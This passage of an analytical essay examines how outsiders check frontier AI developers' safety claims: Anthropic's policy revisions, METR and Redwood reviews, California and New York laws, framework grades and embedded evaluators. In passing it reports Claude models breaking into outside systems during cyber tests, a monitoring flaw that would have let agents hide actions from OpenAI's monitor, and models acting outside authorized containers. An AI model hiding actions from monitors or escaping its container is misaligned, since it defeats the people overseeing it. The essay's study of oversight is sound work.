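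They still object that the new policy makes it easier to release a dangerous model, because a company that publishes a report admitting to unacceptable risk will cause less outcry than one that breaks a pledge to pause. They think Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve any model above a certain capability, and that it should campaign harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, took the change as a sign that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up.

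One of the remaining factual disputes is whether a company works as hard towards a public goal as towards a condition for launching a model. Anthropic counts ASL-3 as a success of the old policy because having to comply made it build better classifiers. Karnofsky agrees that the company's models wouldn't otherwise have become so resistant to jailbreaks. Many teams with other priorities had to fit the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap, deal with annoyed customers and get cloud partners to run them too. He isn't sure the result was worth so much effort, and he suspects that the similar push to protect model weights took attention away from duller security work.

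Critics could reply that this success came from the kind of rule Anthropic has given up. Karnofsky answers that the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly committed to the goal, rather than from the threat of a pause. The non-binding goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are now a test of this. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed a harder goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it judged at least as good as all its outside bounty hunters together. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goals because they looked achievable. None required it to hold back a valuable model, so the results don't show whether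 Anthropic would keep to a non-binding goal that conflicted with a launch.

Another factual question is whether other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, but there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

Who relied on the pledge is also partly a question of fact. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. The commenter aysja wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few people had said exactly who promised them what.

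The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a promise, which evidence can't settle. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the version he inherited had an exception for careless rivals. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, with no presumption against loosening the policy. His critics reply that a company hasn't committed to pausing under certain conditions if it can change the conditions whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that "whenever it likes" is unfair, since this revision took him a year of work. One critic suggested that Anthropic should have presented the policy from the start as an internal document published for transparency.

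The critics have the stronger argument. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it left the wider exception off its list of notable changes. A reader could reasonably have taken that commitment at face value, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. There is also a practical reason for a presumption against loosening a commitment. The company holds most of the evidence about whether a change is wise, and a promise is useful to outsiders because they don't have to judge the merits each time.

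Karnofsky is right, though, that a presumption shouldn't become a ban, because companies would then keep bad rules or never write strict ones. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the dropped commitment among reasons to doubt Anthropic, and Amodei responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those choices are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but they don't show whether it can bind itself, which was Calvin's complaint.

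Both problems would shrink if a company committed to publish any loosening of its policy 60 days before it takes effect, and to keep applying the old text to models it has already begun to test. The company could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't change a threshold to benefit a model that is about to cross it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to announce its May 2025 change to insider security in March, or activate ASL-3 under the stricter standard.

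## Checking a developer's claims from outside

A 60-day notice rule, like any other rule in these policies, helps only if someone besides the company's leaders can tell whether the company followed it. Several kinds of people try to check, but most either see a lot of evidence or have some power over the company, but not both.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
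| Reviewers the company invites | Whatever their agreement allows, sometimes including unpublished reports and internal data | Nothing, though they may be able to publish criticism |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents it demands and models it evaluates itself | Corrective steps and fines |
| California's attorney general | Published frameworks, and whatever an investigation turns up | Civil penalties, through a court |
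| Groups that rate companies | Mostly published documents | Nothing |
| Employees | Much of the company's internal work | Nothing directly, though they can go to the board, the authorities or the public |

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is heavily redacted. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it underestimates a model's capabilities, it may avoid the review that could have corrected the mistake. The Trust can guard against this by asking for a review itself.

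Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

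Reviewers receive the report almost unredacted, except where sharing it would break the law or make Anthropic lose a legal right. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of its reasoning, any key claims they reject, and whether its redactions to the public version were reasonable. They may criticize Anthropic's conduct too, but they can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, size or cost.

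Reviewers, however, receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it and decided what it means for development and release. They get it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. A harsh review could embarrass Anthropic, but the policy doesn't require the company to wait for it. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. About once a year it also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

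### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on terms that gave METR fewer rights than these. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

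METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

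This is much less reassuring than the headline agreement. An argument that rests on limited ability weakens as models improve, and Anthropic has to replace it with an argument about safeguards or alignment before it fails. METR's doubt about the methods is the bigger problem, because a method that usually produces a low-risk result even when the risk is high provides little evidence. In an example with invented numbers, an assessment produces a low-risk result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially put the chance of high risk at 10% should still put it at about 9% after seeing a low-risk result.

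Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether a company that has one has blocked other reviews. They can only see that Anthropic allowed this one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had better terms, since METR could tell readers about any important redactions.

Outside review can also help before the reviewers have written anything, because preparing for it can lead a developer to find problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber evaluations, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained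 a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic might have found eventually without the review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, but found no other incidents as severe.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves whether to involve outside reviewers, so reviewers' rights depend on each agreement. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

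OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had done so. This restriction is worse for readers than the redactions themselves, because readers who know something is missing can at least discount the conclusions. The evaluators found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

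METR says it has worked with Google DeepMind on pilot risk assessments. But METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of a Google DeepMind report. Anthropic therefore attracts most of the published criticism partly because it lets people publish it, which matters when comparing the three companies' reputations.

### What California and New York require

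California's Senate Bill 53 has turned part of this voluntary system into law since January 2026. A developer above the law's compute and revenue limits must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain what thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the law doesn't say what those thresholds should be. The developer must also:

- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in it;
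- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with its reasons;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

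Only the attorney general can sue under these rules, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

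The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of the California law, but the attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. A $1 million penalty would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's or Anthropic's size. An investigation might worry a company more, since it could force it to disclose internal documents about how it judged a threshold.

California's law doesn't give the state the power to stop a release. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that governments should have that power. A federal law could replace the state rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, and Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the bill seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model.

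Legislators can ask for more than the law requires, but one member of Congress can't compel a company to answer a letter. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic on 10 August 2026 about the break-ins during its cyber tests. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't released the logs he wanted or fully answered most of his questions. One of these questions was how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized container. An outsider would need information like this to judge Anthropic's threshold for sabotage.

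### Which document the law enforces

Senate Bill 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law, but that framework doesn't have to be the company's best-known safety policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework, which also includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

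A separate compliance document makes practical sense because the laws have their own definitions and reporting duties. Without one, a company that operates in several places would have to rewrite its main policy whenever a law changed. But keeping the documents separate also means that a strict promise in the main policy may have no legal force. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to its Responsible Scaling Policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

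The legal duty to follow a framework therefore probably applies to these compliance documents, and to the voluntary thresholds only where a compliance document repeats them. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could now reply that the law applies to the Frontier Governance Framework instead. The voluntary policies might still matter in court, because a company that falsely claimed to be following one could be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

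The legal documents go further than the voluntary ones in some respects. OpenAI's, for example, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in its Preparedness Framework. Making every voluntary promise enforceable would give companies a reason to promise less. A simpler improvement would be for each company to publish a table of its voluntary thresholds, marking which ones it considers legally binding. Customers, employees and regulators would then know before any dispute which promises a court might enforce.

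### Grading the frameworks

Anyone can grade a published framework without the company's permission. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI's researchers graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%.

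For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. None of the eight companies scored above a D on existential safety, which includes their plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people.

In both exercises, the graders found that the policies fall well short of what they want, but the rankings deserve less trust than this shared finding. A company's total score depends on how much weight the graders give each part of its policy. If one company scored 60% on thresholds and 20% on governance, and another scored 30% and 50%, they would tie at 40% with equal weights. If thresholds counted double, the first would lead by 47% to 37%. The grades also go out of date quickly because companies often revise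 their policies.

A good framework also doesn't show that a company follows it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) describes eleven months in which the required classifiers didn't cover exchanges with contractors, leaving roughly 400,000 a day unfiltered. Anyone grading the policy during those months would have given Anthropic credit for its classifiers. The public learned about the gap from Anthropic's own Risk Report, in which the company has to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report. That requirement worked here, but it depended on the company noticing the problem and admitting it.

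### Employees who speak up

Employees are in a better position than graders to notice a missing filter. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options must include at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect staff who report from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, including on complaints it found baseless. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

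These protections are useful, but the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgment calls about what the policy means. If an employee thinks the company has misread an ambiguous threshold, the officer's interpretation may settle the matter. The policy says Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious violation, so the board could learn of one that outsiders never hear about.

Senate Bill 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report their company to the authorities. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an ordinary product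 team who found the same evidence might not qualify.

Some employees have instead resigned publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his argument that the problem lies in the companies' culture, at a deeper level than specific rules or new laws. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers the same week.

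Robinson's account deserves particular attention because he was in charge of writing system cards, the main evidence outsiders have about how a company applied its thresholds. But a general complaint about culture is hard to check. A resignation can lead regulators and journalists to scrutinize a company more closely, but they would know what to investigate if someone reported that a specific model had crossed a specific threshold.

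### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The first step in his plan was to bring independent evaluators into the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

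Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

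Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

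| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can remove only narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly explain why it disagrees with a removal without revealing what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Excluding architecture is the most awkward, because architecture can affect risk, for example by determining whether people can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but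 says it generally tries to share them after an internal check when they really matter.

These terms are much better than those METR had for its October review of the misalignment argument, but other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is at the first level, so Anthropic must approve what it publishes. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

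Evaluators' financial ties to developers may also affect their independence. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though they have given it access to models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, is an AI business owned by Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but its stake in the partnership gives it an obvious reason to soften any criticism.

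Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR works under an agreement with the company it is examining. If METR finds that Anthropic has misjudged a threshold, it can tell the public but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

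In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, says evaluators could usefully verify promises and audit safety policies, but worries that people are moving too quickly. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are settled rules for what the figures mean. AI companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and nobody has a settled way to measure it. She argues that the field can't develop such standards if everyone has to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see. If she is right, an evaluator's conclusion is less valuable than the evidence behind it, and giving six people access to that evidence can't fully replace publishing it.

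METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access and redactions. Anthropic's terms partly meet these proposals. OpenAI followed in November with its pilot involving four outside groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That agreement is easier to meet than Anthropic's arrangement with METR, because a company could work with an outside evaluator without giving it a desk, internal data or the right to publish.

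Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, so either could replace a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one. A public body could prevent this by choosing the evaluators itself and setting minimum terms for access and publication. The companies could still protect their trade secrets.
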